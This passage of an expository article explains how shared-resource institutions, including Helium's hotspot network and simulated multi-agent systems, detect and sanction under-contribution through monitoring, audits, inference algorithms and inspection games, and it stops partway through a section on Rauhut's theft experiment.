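# Monitoring, auditing and graduated sanctions in open multi-agent institutions

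## The problem of compliance in an open institution

Monitoring, auditing and graduated sanctions are ways for a group that shares a resource to get its members to keep the rules they agreed on. Monitoring is watching what members do. Auditing is examining one member closely, which takes some effort. Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and rise if a member offends again. Political scientists and economists have studied these methods in fisheries, irrigation systems and tax collection. Computer scientists took up the same questions when they began to build networks of devices and programs that belong to different owners, because nobody can order them to cooperate or look inside them to see whether they do.

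In this literature, an institution is a set of agreed rules that determine who may do what with a shared resource and what happens when someone breaks a rule. The usage goes back to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who in *Governing the Commons* (1990) counted only "working rules", the ones people actually use, monitor and enforce.

### A network that its members supply

Helium is a wireless network for sensors and other small connected devices. Its members provide coverage by setting up radio stations called hotspots, and until 2026 they earned cryptocurrency tokens for doing so. The network tested that coverage with a procedure called Proof of Coverage, which *Consensus Algorithms of Distributed Ledger Technology* (2023) describes. A challenged hotspot transmitted encrypted data as a beacon, neighbouring hotspots that picked it up acted as witnesses, and the sender and witnesses all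 collected tokens. The procedure depended on participants reporting their coverage honestly.

Many Helium hotspots were not where their owners claimed. In January 2022 the network's members approved a deny list, to be run by the company Nova Labs, that would stop listed hotspots from earning coverage rewards. Helium's *IOT Denylist Evolution* (2023) describes the automatic tests behind the revised list. One checks the terrain between the claimed positions of two hotspots. A hotspot that reports contact through mountains far more often than the network average is probably not where its owner claims. Another test compares hotspots' witnesses, the other hotspots that report receiving their signals. Hotspots close together tend to share witnesses and distant ones do not. If hotspots share as many witnesses when their claimed positions are far apart, this suggests that they sit side by side or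 that someone is relaying signals between them.

The original tests were easy to run but sometimes wrong. Owners could ask for their hotspots to be removed from the list, but many who had cheated sent in false evidence, and the volunteers reviewing requests could not keep up, so some hotspots waited weeks or months. In a separate note, Helium (2023) describes "blame by association", in which an honest hotspot surrounded by cheats looks like part of the scheme, and concedes that the available data probably allow no good solution. From August 2023 the network rebuilt the list every week and dropped hotspots whose behaviour had improved. Owners could then appeal against the listing method but no longer against individual listings.

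In 2026 the members voted to stop paying for coverage and to pay only for data carried. HeliumGeek's *HIP 149 Passed*, a third-party guide to the change, counted 163,607 sensor-network hotspots that earned rewards on 24 June, of which 114,267 earned them from coverage alone. An honest hotspot with no customers nearby would also fall in this group, so the figure does not measure cheating. Carried data is harder to fake than a claim of coverage, but cheating was not the only motive for the change. Helium also argued that its subsidy to hotspot owners was unsustainable. In August 2026 the network's Advisory Council recommended that Nova Labs hand the sensor network to another operator, or shut it down if none came forward.

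### Open systems, common pools and what the institution can see

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) describes an open system as one with components of unknown origin and no central controller, common goal or common knowledge. Designers of such a system have to expect both deliberate and accidental violations. Helium fits most of this description, though a company ran the deny list on the members' behalf.

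The common pool is the shared stock to which members contribute and from which they draw. Ostrom calls it a "common-pool resource", a natural or man-made system large enough that excluding people is costly but not impossible. What one person takes is no longer available to others, unlike a weather forecast, which any number of people can use. Some pools, such as fishing grounds, refill naturally. In others, which Pitt and colleagues call endogenous, the members must supply the resource themselves. A local energy grid is often a mixture, supplied by both power stations and households with solar panels.

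When members supply the pool themselves, they can cheat in other ways besides taking too much. Pitt and Mertzani's lectures *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describe a round in which each agent finds out what it has and needs, makes a demand, contributes to the pool, receives an allocation and takes some amount out. An agent can demand more than it needs, contribute less than it has, or take more than its allocation.

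Taking too much is the easiest of these to catch, because the institution set the allocation itself and only has to meter what the member takes. To catch a member who contributes too little, the institution must know what that member had available, and usually only the member knows that. This is the problem of partial observability, in which the institution observes only some of what members do and have, and with error. Full disclosure, meaning that members reveal everything needed to verify compliance, would solve this problem, but an open system cannot require it.

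Checking also uses resources. A battery-powered sensor that uses energy to watch its neighbours has less left for sensing. In Pitt and colleagues' simulation, observing one member once took 50 units from the pool, about what a member typically asked for in a round.

### The linear public good game

Pitt and colleagues describe the temptation to under-contribute, that is, to give the pool less than the rules require, with a standard model from economics. Each of n members holds one unit of a resource and decides independently what part of it, rᵢ, to put into the pool. Member i then receives

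uᵢ = (α/n) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + β · (1 − rᵢ)

The first term is the member's equal share of what the pool produces, and the second is the value of what the member kept. The game is a dilemma because a unit in the pool is worth more to the group than a unit held back (α > β), but the contributor's own share of that unit is worth less than keeping it (α/n < β).

In an institution of ten members with α = 2 and β = 1, each member receives 2 if all contribute everything and 1 if nobody contributes. If nine contribute and one keeps its unit, everyone receives 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from the pool. The free-rider also has its own unit, so it ends up with 2.8, which is 0.8 more than if it had contributed.

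| Free-riders | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 10 | – | 1.0 | 10 |

The gain from cheating is β − α/n, here 0.8, whatever the other nine members do. A member who cares only about its own payoff therefore contributes nothing, and ten such members each get half of what they would if all contributed. Once six members free-ride, the remaining contributors get 0.8 each, less than if nobody had contributed. A single free-rider reduces each other member's payoff by only 0.2, which they could easily mistake for a bad round in a pool with noisy measurements.

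The gain from cheating grows with the size of the group, and with a hundred members and the same α and β it is 0.98. This loosely fits an assumption that *Community Networks and Sustainability* (2017) reports from the design of wireless networks, that free-riding appears only after the number of participants starts to grow. But there the explanation is that the founding volunteers hold principles that rule out free-riding.

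A penalty above 0.8 would make contributing the better choice if the institution caught every cheat. Ostrom makes the general point that breaking a rule benefits a member more than keeping it unless someone detects the breach and imposes a large enough sanction. Full cooperation brings the ten members 20 units a round instead of 10, so an institution that used more than 10 units a round on checking would leave them worse off than having no institution.

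The model splits the product equally, so no one can take too much, but Ostrom observed that in practice users have little reason to maintain a resource without a fair and orderly way of sharing it. She also warned against assuming that every commons has the model's structure. On many irrigation systems, farmers' basic choices are whether to steal water and whether to watch for others stealing it, and a game built on those choices has no single equilibrium. The amount of stealing and watching depends on the number of users, the gain from stealing, the cost of monitoring, the punishment, and the reward to a monitor who catches someone.

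### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation works for generations, and listed what their institutions had in common:

1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may draw on the resource and where the resource ends.
2. Fit with local conditions. Limits on taking suit the place, and match what users must put in.
3. Collective choice. Most people whom the everyday rules affect can take part in changing them.
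4. Monitoring. Monitors actively audit both the state of the resource and the conduct of its users, and they either answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Graduated sanctions. Users who break the everyday rules are likely to receive penalties that depend on the seriousness and the context of the offence. Other users impose these penalties, or officials who answer to the users do, or both.
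6. Conflict resolution. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Recognition. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to devise their own institutions.
8. Nesting. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, several layers of organisation divide the work.

Monitoring and graduated sanctions were the surprising entries in Ostrom's list of design principles. Theory predicted that members would not police one another, because punishing burdens whoever does it while the benefit is spread over the whole group. Ostrom found that they did, and that first penalties were low. She called the list "still quite speculative" and would not claim that every principle was necessary. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a later restatement in the journal *Ecology and Society*, loosens the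 rule on monitors, requiring only that those who are not users themselves be "at least partially accountable" to users.

Helium's deny list had a monitor authorized by the members, but its sanctions were not graduated, since a listed hotspot lost all its coverage rewards at once. Guifi.net, a community network that its participants build and run, comes closer to the fifth principle. *Community Networks and Sustainability* reports that the network's procedure for conflicts over the shared infrastructure includes a scale of graduated sanctions.

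### The principles as software

An electronic institution has its roles, rules and procedures in computational form, so that programs can act under them. Pitt and Mertzani call it self-organising when its members select and modify the rules themselves. Pitt and colleagues wrote the first six of Ostrom's design principles as logical rules. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance, treats the principles as ways of shifting selection pressure towards cooperation.

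They used the Event Calculus, a formal language for recording which actions happen and which facts begin or cease to hold as a result. They met the principle of recognition by including no outside authority in the model, and left nesting to later research. Their rules separate what an agent can physically do, what it has the power to do and what it has permission to do. A member may be physically able to take more than its ration but not have permission to do so. An outsider can send a demand but lacks the power to make it count, so the institution treats the message as noise.

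The institution has four main roles. Members make demands, vote on the allocation method and draw on the pool. A gatekeeper admits applicants, a monitor reports on members, and a head allocates resources, appoints the gatekeeper and the monitor, imposes sanctions and hears appeals. The software meets Ostrom's condition on monitors by requiring the monitor to be a member.

Suppose a member takes more than the ration the head allocated to it. The monitor reports the amount. The software compares it with the ration and adds one to the member's offence count, and the head may then raise the member's sanction level to match the count. At level 1 the member loses the power to make demands. The head can later restore that power by resetting the level to zero, but the offence stays on the record, so the next one takes the member to level 2. The gatekeeper may then exclude the member if the institution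 has set its exclusion threshold at that level. If the head upholds an appeal, the sanction level and the offence count each drop by one. Institutions can be more or less tolerant depending on their exclusion threshold and how often they monitor members.

The weak point is that the software counts an offence by the amount the monitor reported, which may differ from the amount the member took. Pitt and colleagues say they assume a completely reliable monitor. The head also judges appeals against its own sanctions. The rules they wrote out deal with taking too much from a pool that the environment refills, where the institution already knows what each member was due. They conclude that the principles are "necessary and sufficient" for enduring electronic institutions, which is a stronger claim than any Ostrom made, and they base it on simulations that make these assumptions.

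### From act to penalty

A penalty follows a member's act only after an observation, a report and a finding. Suppose one of ten households in a local energy grid feeds in half of what it owes. In the game, everyone's share of the pool drops from 2 to 1.9. The households can tell that something is missing, but not who withheld it or whether a meter is faulty.

A cheap check looks at visible behaviour and sometimes gives the wrong answer. Here it might compare each household's supply with that of neighbours whose panels get the same sun, but it could not distinguish a cheat from a household with a dirty panel. An audit costs more but establishes, or nearly establishes, what a member did or had, for instance through a visit to read the battery and inspect the wiring. Helium's terrain test is a cheap check. Its volunteer reviews were meant to serve as audits, but the volunteers depended on evidence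 that the owners themselves supplied.

The monitor, a person or a program, then reports what it saw, reports something else, or stays silent. If the institution accepts the report, it records a finding, which is a conclusion that the member broke a rule. A finding against a member who complied is a false alarm. The sanction is the institution's response to the finding, and it can range from a small fine through suspension (temporary loss of access to the pool) to exclusion (permanent loss of access).

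A breach is punished only if it leaves a visible trace, a monitor reports the trace, the report leads to a finding, and the finding leads to a sanction. If half of breaches leave a visible trace, the monitor reports eight traces in ten, and nine reports in ten lead to a finding, then 36 per cent of breaches can be sanctioned (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). Mistaken accusations go through the same steps. Helium's original deny list had almost nothing between finding and sanction, because a listing itself stopped the rewards. An owner whom the tests had wrongly flagged therefore went without coverage income until a volunteer reviewed the case.

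## Detecting under-contribution that cannot be seen directly

In the linear public good game every member holds one unit, so a member who contributes 0.7 has clearly kept 0.3. Members of a real pool have different amounts to give, and these amounts change from round to round. Pitt and Schaumeier devised a version of the game for this situation in 2012, and *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems* (Pitt, Busquets and Riveret, 2013) describes it in detail.

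### What the institution can verify

Each member has six values in every round, all between 0 and 1. (The letter r, which stood for contributions in the simpler game, here stands for allocations.)

| Value | Symbol | How the institution learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources available | g | Private: only by disclosure or an audit |
| Need | q | Private: only by disclosure or an audit |
| Demand | d | The member declares it |
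| Provision (what the member puts in) | p | By metering, at a cost, or by disclosure |
| Allocation | r | The head computes it |
| Appropriation (what the member takes out) | r′ | By metering, at a cost, or by disclosure |

A member always needs more than it has (q > g), so nobody can manage alone. At the end of the round it holds what it took from the pool plus what it never put in, R = r′ + (g − p). Each unit it needs is worth a to the member, each unit beyond its need is worth b, and each unit it still lacks costs it c:

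U = a·q + b·(R − q) if R ≥ q

U = a·R − c·(q − R) otherwise

An extra unit is therefore worth a + c to a member that has less than it needs, and such a member may hold something back because of the shortage rather than out of greed.

The institution has a rule against each way of cheating. A member must contribute everything it has available (p = g), take no more than its allocation (r′ ≤ r), and demand no more than it needs (d ≤ q). The institution can know both values only for the rule on taking. For the other two rules, it can see what a member contributes (p) and demands (d), but what the member has available (g) and needs (q) is private.

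Suppose two households in a local energy grid each feed in 0.3 units, but one had 0.3 available and the other had 0.6. Their meter readings are the same, though the second household broke the rule by withholding 0.3. If each is then allocated 0.4, the honest household ends the round with 0.4 and the other with 0.7. Pitt and colleagues conclude that an institution that cannot audit private values can monitor what members provide but cannot verify that they comply. In their simulation, agents withheld resources with a set probability and the institution could not catch them.

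An institution can replace such a rule with one it can check. In an earlier experiment that Pitt and colleagues also describe, a member complied if it gave at least the group's average contribution from the previous round. A monitor needs only metered amounts to apply that rule. But the rule suits a group whose members all have the same amount to give, as they did in that experiment. Where holdings differ, a poor member that gives all it has can fall below the average and break the rule, while a rich member can comply by giving the average and keep the rest.

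### Sources of evidence

If one member takes too much and the pool runs out before everyone has collected, another member goes short. The rules allow a member who collected less than its allocation to report a violation. Pitt and colleagues print part of the event log from one such round. One member demanded 0.404 units and the head allocated it the full amount. Another demanded 0.932 and was allocated 0.409, but disclosed that it had collected only 0.278. The head then metered the first member's withdrawal at 0.535, which exceeded its allocation by 0.131, the same amount the other member was missing. The rules then allowed the head to sanction the first member and to monitor withdrawals more often.

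Under-contribution leaves no victim with grounds for a report. The head computes the allocations after the contributions arrive, so a member who withholds 0.3 shrinks the pool before anyone has a claim on it. Everyone can then collect their full allocation, which is slightly smaller than it would have been. The shortfall can be detected only by comparing the pool with a forecast, such as the total that a day's sunshine normally produces, and even then the comparison does not identify who withheld.

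Comparing similar members can help identify an under-contributor. In federated learning, for example, several parties train one AI model together. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. A free-rider sends changes that add little or nothing. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) describes a method that scores each party's contribution from those changes alone, without test data or self-reports, and flags parties with outlying scores as free-riders. In experiments with five parties, one of them a free-rider, the method identified the free-rider with high accuracy in the middle and later phases of training.

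Outlier tests depend on most members being honest. Suppose contributors score 1 and free-riders score 0. With one free-rider in a group of five, the free-rider is two standard deviations from the group's average, the furthest any member of a group that size can be. With two free-riders, the distance falls to 1.2. With three, the two remaining contributors are further from the average than the free-riders are, so the test would flag the honest members. The members being compared must also be in similar circumstances, since a household shaded by a tall tree will be an outlier every day even if it is honest.

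A different approach is to make members' own records hard to falsify. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that keeps a secure record of the messages each computer in a network sends and receives. If a fault affects a correct computer, the system eventually detects it and ties it to the culprit with evidence that the culprit cannot refute. Faults that affect no correct computer may go undetected. A correct computer can always defend itself against a false accusation, a protection Helium's hotspot owners lacked when the location tests wrongly flagged them. Such a record would expose a household that told one neighbour it had 0.6 units and another that it had 0.3, but not one that falsely told everyone 0.3, because the record contains what the household said and not what was in its battery.

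The institution can also ask members to declare what they have. A household that withholds will declare only what it gave, so the declaration alone is not evidence of compliance. But the declaration gives an auditor a specific claim that other evidence may contradict. If a household declares 0.3 units, feeds in all of them, and then runs its appliances on 0.5 units that it did not draw from the grid, its declaration was false.

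### Working out unseen actions

Authorities cannot watch sales on a black market, but they can detect the money laundering that follows. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) uses this example to introduce a monitor that infers unobserved actions from observed ones.

In one example, three robots move between six offices, and no robot may enter an occupied office. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. In the first step, the cameras show only robot 1 moving from A to B, which is allowed. In the second step, they show robot 3 moving from A to B.

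From E, robot 3 could have moved to A, D or F in the first step, and only A fits with where the cameras recorded it next. Office A was occupied when the step began, so robot 3 broke the rule. No camera recorded robot 2 in either step. From D it could only have moved to A or E, and both were occupied, so the monitor can conclude, without knowing which office robot 2 entered, that it broke the rule. A monitor that relied only on camera records would have detected neither violation. Criado and Such call robot 3's an identified violation and robot 2's a discovered one.

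Two algorithms carry out this reasoning. The exhaustive one lists every combination of moves that all the unobserved agents could have made together, given what the monitor knows about the situation before and after, and accepts any move that appears in every combination. The computation it needs grows exponentially, and it proved unworkable for most scenarios of realistic size. The approximate algorithm considers one agent at a time. If only one move is possible for an agent, the monitor accepts it, updates what it knows about the situation, and rechecks the remaining agents, since the new information may have ruled out some of their moves. If several moves are possible and all of them are forbidden, the monitor records a violation. The computation this algorithm needs grows only with the square of the number of agents.

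In simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, the approximate algorithm detected these percentages of all violations:

| Corridors with cameras | Cameras alone | Approximate: identified | Approximate: discovered | Approximate: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 | 10 | 81 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 | 4 | 95 |

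Inference helps most when the monitor can already observe a fair amount. It added 26 percentage points when 60% of the corridors had cameras, but without any cameras there were no observations to infer from.

In buildings small enough for the exhaustive algorithm, the approximate algorithm performed about equally well. The exhaustive algorithm did better when Criado and Such generated scenarios at random, with several rules and with actions that depended on what other agents did at the same time. In groups of up to five agents, when each action had a 40% chance of being observed, direct observation caught 32% of violations, the approximate algorithm 45% and the exhaustive one 56%. The approximate algorithm considers agents one at a time, so it misses cases in which two moves are each possible but cannot have happened together.

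Both algorithms avoid false alarms because the monitor accepts only what must have happened. This guarantee holds if the monitor's list of possible actions is complete, which it may not be in an open system. For example, if robot 2 could also have stayed where it was, the inference that it broke the rule would be invalid.

Under-contribution is also harder to infer than trespassing. One forbidden act, such as entering an occupied office, is enough to establish a violation, but a member breaks an obligation to contribute by not doing something. In Criado and Such's model, a monitor with partial information can establish that an agent met an obligation, but it can establish that an agent failed to meet one only if it knows what every agent did in that step.

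A monitor in the energy grid could use the same reasoning to fill in a missing meter reading. If it knows the pool's total and what nine of the ten households contributed, it can subtract to find the tenth household's contribution. This shows how much the household contributed, but not how much it had available. To infer that, the monitor would need to know things like the size of the household's panels, the day's sunshine and the capacity of its battery. If every explanation consistent with these facts involved the household keeping something back, the monitor would have detected a violation without knowing the amount. But if the monitor didn't consider that an inverter might be broken, it could accuse a household that had nothing to give.

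### How far to trust a flag

Most evidence about contributions is less conclusive than this and produces only a suspicion. Consider a pool of 1,000 members in which 10% cheat, and a check that takes few resources and flags 80% of cheats and 5% of honest members. It flags 80 of the 100 cheats and 45 of the 900 honest members, so 64% of the 125 flagged members are guilty. If the institution punished everyone flagged, more than a third of the penalties would fall on honest members, and 20 cheats would still escape. Someone could examine the 125 more closely, but that would take more resources.

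The general formula, for a share π of cheats, a detection rate s and a false-alarm rate f, is

share of flagged members who are guilty = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

The share of flagged members who are guilty depends heavily on how common cheating is. With the same check, 87% of flagged members are guilty if 30% of the pool cheats, but only 25% are guilty if 2% cheats. As an institution reduces cheating, a flagged member therefore becomes less likely to be guilty.

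Repeating the check helps if its errors are independent, meaning that an honest member flagged once is no more likely than other honest members to be flagged again.

| What counts as a finding | Cheats found, of 100 | Honest members found guilty, of 900 | Share of findings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, flagged | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Two checks, flagged at least once | 96 | 88 | 52% |
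| Two checks, flagged both times | 64 | 2 | 97% |
| Three checks, flagged at least twice | 90 | 7 | 93% |

With two checks, acting on any flag catches more cheats than a single check, but nearly half of the findings are wrong. Requiring both checks to raise a flag nearly eliminates false findings but misses over a third of the cheats. Running three checks and requiring two flags catches more cheats than a single check and produces fewer false findings, but takes three times the work.

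But errors are often not independent. Suppose that 36 of the 45 honest members who were flagged have shaded roofs, which make the check flag them every time, and that the other 9 were flagged by chance. A second check then clears almost all of the 9 but none of the 36. It also misses some of the cheats and flags only 64 of them again. The members flagged both times are 64 cheats and about 36 honest members, so the share who are guilty is still about 64%. The second check has used some of the pool's resources and let 16 more cheats off, and the institution can be no more confident that the members still flagged are guilty.

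The shaded roofs illustrate a general difficulty in telling members who cannot give from members who will not. A low meter reading is consistent with malice, accident or necessity. More readings of the same kind make it more certain that the household gives little, but they do not show why. To learn why, the institution needs evidence of what the household had available to give, either from an audit or from a comparison with neighbours whose roofs are equally shaded.

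### When only the total is visible

Some institutions cannot meter individual contributions to a pool and see only the total. They can still respond to a shortfall by penalising the whole group. Bengt Holmström analysed this possibility in 1982 for teams whose members share what they produce. His main result is that if the team always shares out its entire product, no way of dividing it will lead self-interested members to put in the efficient amount of effort. Border (2004) works through the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*.

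The linear game of ten members shows why. Each unit contributed produces 2, and each unit withheld is worth 1 to the member who keeps it. If one member withholds its unit, the product falls from 20 to 18. To deter that member, the rule must cut its share by at least 1. Since nobody knows which member it was, the rule must cut all ten shares by at least 1, or at least 10 in total. But the team shares out everything it produces, so when the product falls by 2, the shares can fall by only 2 in total. The same argument applies to any group of n members in which n units of private gain exceed the product of one contributed unit (nβ > α). This is also the condition that makes the game a dilemma.

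The solution is to destroy part of the product. Border gives an example in which each member receives a fixed payment if the total reaches the target and nothing otherwise. In the linear game, the payment could be 1.9 each when the pool produces the full 20. A member that withholds its unit ends up with only that 1 instead of 1.9, so it does better to contribute.

The rule also penalizes members who contributed. If one member of a group of ten still withholds, the other nine get nothing, whereas they would have had 1.8 each under equal sharing and 1 each without any institution. Accidental failures have the same effect. If each member accidentally fails to deliver in one round out of a hundred, a group of ten misses its target in about 10% of rounds and a group of a hundred in 63%. Members of the larger group would then receive 0.7 a round on average, less than the 1 they would have by keeping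 their units. The group can also settle into contributing nothing, because a member who expects even one other to withhold has no reason to contribute.

The 18 units that the rule forfeits are a further problem, because after a shortfall every member would prefer to share them out. If the group expects to do that, the threat no longer deters anyone. An outsider could keep the money, but a self-governing institution may not have one. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, examined what he called a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member except one when output is low. The spared member receives what the others forfeit, so nothing leaves the group. Nobody can know in advance who will be spared, because that member could then shirk without being punished. If the group draws lots, a lone cheat among ten members has one chance in ten of collecting what the others forfeit.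 Rasmusen found that when members are averse to risk, this contract can achieve the efficient result in more cases than any other that shares out the whole product. He also found that destroying part of the product achieves the efficient result when members are indifferent to risk, but generally not when they are averse to it.

Groups that meet repeatedly can also suspend cooperation for a time. Economists worked this out for cartels, whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. This harms customers, but a cartel has the same enforcement problem as a common pool, with restraint in place of contributions. A firm that secretly produces too much lowers the market price, but so does a fall in demand. Clarke (1983) credits the economist George Stigler with observing that apparent cheating in a cartel may be only an outlying data point.

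Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose firms can see the market price but not one another's output or the state of demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperating. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. The arrangement holds when the added risk of a spell of low profits just offsets the extra profit.

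In this model no firm ever cheats, but punishments still happen. Every firm knows that a low price came from weak demand, because it can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce. The firms still have to punish low prices, because overproducing would become profitable if they didn't. Green and Porter give an example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of the weeks when the firms are cooperating, and each punishment lasts ten weeks. Cooperation then lasts 40 weeks on average, so punishments happen about once a year and take up a fifth of the cartel's time. Porter estimated similar figures for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s.

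In the linear game of ten, the same schedule would give each member 2 in cooperative rounds and 1 in punishment rounds, or 1.8 on average. Members who have never withheld anything lose the same 0.2 a round as everyone else. The schedule deters members who value later rounds as much as the present one only if withholding a single unit raises the chance of a punishment from 2.5% to at least 12.5%. That is possible in a group of ten, where one unit in ten would be missing, if the total is not too noisy. In a group of a hundred, the chance would have to rise to nearly 15%, although only one unit in a hundred would be missing.

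Green and Porter assume that firms cannot single out a suspected cheat. If an institution can, even an unreliable check spares honest members much of this loss. Suppose all ten members face the earlier check every round, and it flags 80% of cheats and 5% of honest members. Withholding gains a member 0.8 and raises its chance of being flagged by 75 percentage points, so a fine of about 1.07 per flag is enough to deter it. An honest member would then pay an average of 0.05 a round in undeserved fines, a quarter of what it loses under collective punishment, but the pool would also have to pay for ten checks a round.

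## How often to audit

The cheap check in the last example looked at all ten members every round. An audit costs more, so the institution has to decide how many to run. Suppose for now that audits are never wrong, and that each one costs the pool 0.5 units, half of what a member must contribute each round.

### The deterrence condition

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people decide whether to break the law much as they make other choices, by comparing the gain with the punishment and the chance of getting caught. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, write the expected payoff of an offence as g − c·p, where g is the gain, c the chance of detection and p the punishment. Someone who cares only about this sum will keep the rule if

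c · p ≥ g

In the linear game of ten members, where withholding a unit gains a member 0.8, a penalty of 0.8 is enough if the institution audits everyone in every round. If each member has a 10% chance of an audit, the penalty must be 8. The institution can impose that penalty by suspending the member for about eight rounds. A suspended member loses 1 a round, because it keeps its own unit instead of receiving the 2 that a member in good standing gets.

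| Chance of an audit | Penalty needed | Rounds of suspension | Audit cost per member per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 8 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 16 | 16 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 80 | 80 | 0.005 |

Cooperation is worth 1 a round to each member, so auditing everyone would use up half of that gain and auditing at 10% only a twentieth. Cutting the audit rate from 100% to 10% saves 0.45 per member per round, while cutting it from 10% to 1% saves only another 0.045 and needs a penalty ten times as large.

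The simplest way to give ten members a 10% chance each is to draw one name by lot every round and leave every name in the draw. If the institution skipped whoever it had just audited, that member could cheat safely in the next round. A fixed stock of audits has a similar weakness. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with fewer inspections than rounds and an inspectee who can count them. Once the inspections run out, the inspectee breaks the rules for as long as it gains by doing so. An inspector with one inspection should therefore tend to save it. With ten rounds and a penalty of 8, the inspector's best plan is to inspect with a chance of about 5% in each of the first nine rounds and 53% in the last. A pool that pays for one audit every round avoids this problem because its audits don't run out.

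### Why enormous penalties do not replace audits

What members have to lose limits how far an institution can raise penalties to make audits rarer. According to the table, a penalty of 800 would let an institution audit each member once in a thousand rounds, using almost no resources, but no member has 800 units to lose. The heaviest sanction in an open institution is usually exclusion, and its severity depends on what the member expected to receive by staying.

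| Member's situation | Most it can lose | Lowest audit rate that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays, and values each round at 95% of the one before | 19 | 4% |
| Stays, and values each round at 80% of the one before | 4 | 20% |
| Values rounds at 95%, but could join another pool that pays 1.8 | 3.8 | 21% |
| Will leave after three more rounds | 3 | 27% |
| Will leave now | 0 | None |

Suspension will not deter a member in its last round, even if the institution is certain to audit it. To deter that member, the institution would have to hold something of the member's that it could keep, such as a deposit. The members who most need auditing are therefore those with the weakest ties to the pool, and a single audit rate for everyone will be too low for them or wasteful for the rest.

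Large penalties also make mistakes more serious. Suppose one audit in a hundred wrongly finds an honest member guilty. At a 10% audit rate, the group of ten audits one member a round on average, and about once in 100 rounds it suspends an honest member for eight rounds. At a 1% rate this happens about once in 1,000 rounds, but the suspension lasts 80 rounds. The average loss is the same, 0.008 per member per round, but it falls on fewer members. A risk-averse member would be worse off at the 1% rate and might not join.

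It is less clear that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) ran an experiment in which people could steal, and varied both the kind of sanction and the balance between convicting innocent people and acquitting guilty ones. Stealing fell most when a non-monetary sanction was combined with a severe procedure. They suggest that fines, and procedures that favour the defendant, are less effective at conveying that an act is wrong. An institution might deter more cheating by accepting more false findings of guilt, but this would harm honest members.

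### When the auditor cannot commit to a rate

The deterrence condition takes the audit rate as given. But someone has to carry out the audits, and that agent has costs and rewards of its own. Suppose the auditor pays the 0.5 for each audit and receives 5 for each cheat it catches. The penalty for a cheat is 8. The auditor and a member choose at the same time, and their payoffs, compared with a round in which the member complies and nobody checks, are:

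| | Auditor audits | Auditor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Member cheats | Member −7.2, auditor 4.5 | Member 0.8, auditor 0 |
| Member complies | Member 0, auditor −0.5 | Member 0, auditor 0 |

No fixed pair of choices by the auditor and the member is stable. If the member always complies, auditing wastes money, so the auditor stops. The member then cheats, the auditor starts again, and the member goes back to complying. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with no reason to change.

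The auditor has no reason to change when an audit costs as much as it brings in on average. That happens when the chance of cheating times 5 equals 0.5, so members cheat 10% of the time. Members have no reason to change when the chance of an audit times 8 equals 0.8, so the auditor audits 10% of the time. (The two rates are equal only because of the numbers chosen here.) In general,

rate of cheating = cost of an audit / reward for a catch

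rate of auditing = gain from cheating / penalty

The penalty does not appear in the formula for the cheating rate. If the institution doubles the penalty to 16, the auditor audits 5% of the time and members still cheat 10% of the time. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this for a game between the police and drivers who might speed. A heavier fine reduces speeding at first, but the police then find fewer offenders and patrol less, and drivers go back to speeding as often as before. He found that rewards for good behaviour also leave the rate of offending unchanged. In the pool, a bonus of 0.4 for complying would halve the audit rate and leave cheating at 10%.

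Tsebelis blamed the usual expectation on what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is to treat a thinking opponent as if it were part of nature. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, but a driver deciding whether to speed cannot treat the chance of being caught that way, because the police respond to how much people speed.

In this game the institution can reduce cheating only by changing the auditor's payoffs. If it doubles the reward for a catch to 10, or halves the cost of an audit to 0.25, cheating falls to 5%, because auditing becomes worthwhile when there are fewer cheats to find. The audit rate stays at 10% in both cases.

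### A test with thieves and inspectors

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the prediction in a laboratory experiment with 196 people. They first earned money by answering quiz questions. Half then became inspectees, who could steal from one another, and half became inspectors. In each of 30 periods, the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors, and each inspector was responsible for one inspectee. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check their inspectee and received 10 if there had been a theft.

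The punishment was 6 points in half the periods and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the lower punishment and others with the higher, so Rauhut could separate the effect of the punishment from that of experience. By the formulas, inspectees should steal half the time (5/10) under both punishments, while inspectors should inspect 83% of the time (5/6) under the low punishment and 20% (5/25) under the high one.

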